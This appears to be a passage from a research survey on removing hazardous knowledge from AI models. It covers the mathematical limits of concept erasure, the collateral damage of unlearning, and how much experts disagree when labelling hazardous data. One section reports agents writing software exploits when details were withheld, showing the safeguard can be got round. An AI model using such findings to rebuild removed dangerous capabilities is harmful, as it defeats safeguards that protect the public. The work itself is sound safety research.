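
Under this definition, the unavoidable damage can only grow as models get better at reasoning, because a new rule can add routes but never remove them. But the definition treats a thirty-step deduction the same as a two-step one, although a model is much more likely to fail on the longer one. Also, no one can list all the facts and rules behind a real dangerous ability.

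### Whether withholding rare details is enough

A developer could reply that removal only has to make the ability too difficult to rebuild, not impossible. If every route to a dangerous ability depends on a few specialised details that the model can't work out, removing those details blocks every route and leaves ordinary science mostly intact. Li and colleagues relied on this idea when they targeted expert topics in biology and kept general facts.

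The protein experiments support the reply. Models trained without one family of viruses did worse mainly on that family, so the other data did not supply the missing details. But those tests measured what a model had learned, and an agent with tools and time might work out those details.

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested something closer to this, although they withheld code from the agents' workspace rather than knowledge from the models. They gave AI agents vulnerable software and a description of its flaw, and asked them to write a working exploit. In one condition, the agents also received a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. Security experts had scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working exploit. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without and with this code.

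| Model | Code scored 3 (24 tasks) | Code scored 4 (27 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 → 17 | 15 → 26 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 → 18 | 21 → 26 |

Without the code, the agents were less successful and processed far more text per attempt, but they still completed between 46% and 78% of the tasks. In these tests, withholding details often did not prevent an attack.

Withholding details may work unusually badly for software. An agent with the source code can often find a missing detail by running the program repeatedly, whereas some missing details in biology can only come from laboratory work. Withholding also fails if the detail is easy to find elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that users can put missing information into the prompt.

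### How correlation limits erasure

In the simplest mathematical case, a developer wants to erase one quantity and keep another that is correlated with it. Let $h$ be the harmful quantity, such as how much a passage is about virology, and $b$ the benign one, such as how much it is about medicine. Scale both to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let $c$ be their correlation. Then

$$b = c\,h + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;e,$$

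where $e$ is the part of $b$ that has no correlation with $h$, scaled to a variance of 1.

After all linear trace of $h$ is erased, no weighted sum of the remaining numbers correlates with $h$. A linear prediction of $b$ can then use only $e$, so it explains at most $1 - c^2$ of the variance in $b$. This limit falls as the two subjects become more closely related, from 91% at a correlation of 0.3 to 75% at 0.5, 51% at 0.7 and 19% at 0.9.

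Weak correlations can add up. If a developer erases ten mutually uncorrelated harmful quantities that each have a correlation of 0.3 with $b$, only 10% of the variance in $b$ stays predictable.

Gradient projection and the deletion of overlapping features follow the same formula, with the cosine between two directions in place of $c$. A developer can change that cosine by training the model differently, but reorganising the model does not change the correlation, which is a property of the texts.

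*LEACE* (2023) describes a method that reaches this limit. The paper proves that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing at a concept exactly when every number in the representation has zero covariance with it. Many linear transformations achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance. If $h$ can be read linearly from the representation $x$, the method reduces to

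$$x' = x - \frac{\text{Cov}(x, h)}{\text{Var}(h)}\,(h - \bar{h}),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean of $h$. In words, it subtracts from each number the part that $h$ predicts. Applied to $b$, it leaves $b - c\,h$, which has a variance of exactly $1 - c^2$.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much extra damage a cruder erasure method can do. The researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Erasing the same number of random directions did not raise the loss. Both methods remove the linear traces of the same concept, so at least 1.51 of the 2.55 bits that SAL added were avoidable. Some of the 1.04 bits that LEACE added may be unavoidable, since predicting the next word depends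 on grammar.

The choice of eraser matters less if the rest of the system can adapt. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that when a linear classifier is retrained after erasure without a penalty on large weights, its predictions depend only on which directions the eraser deleted. LEACE and SAL delete the same directions, so they would then do equal damage. In the LLaMA experiment, the rest of the model stayed frozen, which may explain why the two methods differed.

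Their eraser, SPLICE, removes the harmful quantity and preserves the covariance between the representation and the benign quantity. In the two-quantity case, it does this by multiplying $b - c\,h$ by $1/(1 - c^2)$. This helps a frozen model that was trained on the signal at its old strength, but the predictable share of $b$ is still $1 - c^2$.

A developer can calculate such losses in advance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that predicts, from statistics taken before erasure alone, how much erasing one attribute will harm detection of another. The predicted losses tracked the measured ones in tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using representations from four image models. This is encouraging for linear erasure, but unlearning and filtering change a model in more complicated ways.

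### What the linear case leaves out

A quantity can be uncorrelated with $h$ and still contain information about it. For example, if $h$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $h^2$ is uncorrelated with $h$ but determines whether $h$ is 0. Neural networks can use such information because they are nonlinear.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if the altered representations contain no information of any kind about a concept $A$, they keep at most $H(X \mid A)$ of information about the originals $X$, which is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. The proof assumes a finite number of possible representations, each belonging to only one value of the concept.

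The same reasoning applies to a single benign question. Suppose its answer is yes half the time and, whether yes or no, matches the answer to a harmful question 90% of the time. The benign answer contains 1 bit of information, and perfectly erasing the harmful answer leaves at most 0.47 bits of it. If the two answers always match, as when the same fact serves both uses, nothing is left.

Part of the damage also depends on the model. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method for erasing nonlinear traces of attributes such as gender from language models' representations. More capable models separated the attributes better, and erasure then preserved more of the useful information.

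Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower limit for a given image generator. Let $\kappa$ be the share of a concept's region in the model's activation space that overlaps with other concepts. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and $L$ a constant for how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change with the activations. The average change $\gamma$ in other concepts' activations then satisfies

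$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}.$$

The proof needs an extra assumption to get from the share of the target that overlaps with other concepts to the share of other concepts that overlaps with the target. These shares can be very different. For example, "horse" could overlap completely with "donkey" while donkeys make up only a thousandth of everything else the model draws. The limit also applies to changes in activations, which don't necessarily ruin the picture.

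Wang and colleagues tested 13 erasure methods on five concepts. On average, no method both suppressed the target in over 90% of the pictures that named it and kept accuracy on its neighbours above 80%. With STEREO, the most thorough method, accuracy on neighbours averaged only 18%. It was lower where the overlap was larger, dropping from 32% for "castle" (overlap 0.27) to 2% for "dog" (overlap 0.89). But overlap explains only part of the damage. On five further concepts with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83, average accuracy on neighbours fell only from 65% to 59%, a much smaller change than the difference between methods.

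The overlap for "castle" was 0.72 in a newer model, so the subject alone doesn't determine the limit. But in the first model it was 0.77 when measured at an earlier step of image generation, so some of the difference between models may come from which step the researchers measured. They did not test harmful content.

### Where the forget domain ends

The size of the unavoidable damage also depends on what a developer counts as removal. A strict definition requires that no trace of $h$ remain, so the developer keeps only $1 - c^2$ of the variance in $b$. A looser definition lets the developer keep all of $b$, including whatever it reveals about $h$, so $c^2$ of the variance in $h$ stays predictable. At a correlation of 0.3, the two definitions give similar results. At 0.9, the developer must either lose 81% of the variance in the benign quantity or leave 81% of the variance in the harmful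 one predictable.

He and colleagues prove a version of this conflict for yes-or-no labels and show it in chest X-rays. A chest tube often indicates a collapsed lung, so erasing all linear trace of the tube made the diagnosis less accurate. Even then, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative erases only the tube-related differences between patients who share a diagnosis. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although someone who knows the diagnosis can still guess whether there is a tube. A developer who applies this looser definition of erasure to virology would accept that a model with good medical knowledge will know something about viruses.

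The developer also has to choose how much of the subject to remove. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes hazardous and benign knowledge as one continuous space, divided by a boundary that people set for practical reasons. In cybersecurity, a forget domain limited to working exploits would do defenders relatively little harm. Extending it to proofs of concept would make it harder for them to confirm that a flaw is real, and extending it to the analysis of flaws would rule out using the model for ordinary security audits.

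Imposing a sharp boundary on a subject that has none can itself cause damage. The unlearning method in *GONE* enforces such a boundary around its target, and it lowered accuracy on closely related facts in a benchmark that doesn't define the boundary clearly.

### Measuring experts' disagreement

Before removing anything, a developer can ask several experts to label the same sample of documents independently. Checking a classifier against expert labels reveals its mistakes, but when the experts disagree, there may be no correct label to check against.

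The percentage of matching labels can be misleading because some labels match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts agree on 82% of documents. If each marks half of the documents as hazardous, they would agree on 50% by chance, and alpha is about 0.64. If each marks only 10%, they would agree on 82% by chance, and alpha is 0. Hazardous documents are rare in most training data, so the sample should include many documents near the boundary between hazardous and benign.

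Saebo and colleagues had three security experts score the risk of each of 430 proofs of concept on the four-point scale. Agreement among the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.615. Even with detailed instructions, pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time. The researchers drew the line between safe and risky between scores 2 and 3, and pairs agreed on which side a case fell 82.4% of the time.

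Biologists may disagree even more. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experts to each rate the misuse potential of up to four student projects. Ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on the scale. On average, two experts agreed on about 60% of the possible safety measures. The experts' ratings varied as much as students' ratings did. The researchers chose borderline projects, and the experts worked alone, so a panel judging ordinary documents would probably agree more often.

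A small panel can also miss a common opinion. Two of the eight experts who assessed one project recommended stopping it. If a quarter of all experts held that view, a random panel of five would miss it 24% of the time, and a panel of three would miss it 42% of the time.

More explicit definitions may reduce disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three human raters were not unanimous about intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations in the non-violent crime category. Three AI models that had read a detailed definition were not unanimous in only 84. *SciHazard* (2026) reports that a panel of three models, using explicit criteria, gave the same severity level as experts 91% of the time. But models can agree because they share a mistake, and a different group of experts might have chosen different labels.

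A developer can estimate how much the disagreement matters by building two forget sets from the same labels, one with the documents that every expert considers hazardous and one with those that at least one expert does, and forecasting the collateral damage for each. If the forecast loss in medicine is 1% for the narrow set and 6% for the wide one, the developer should settle the definition of hazardous before looking for a better removal method.
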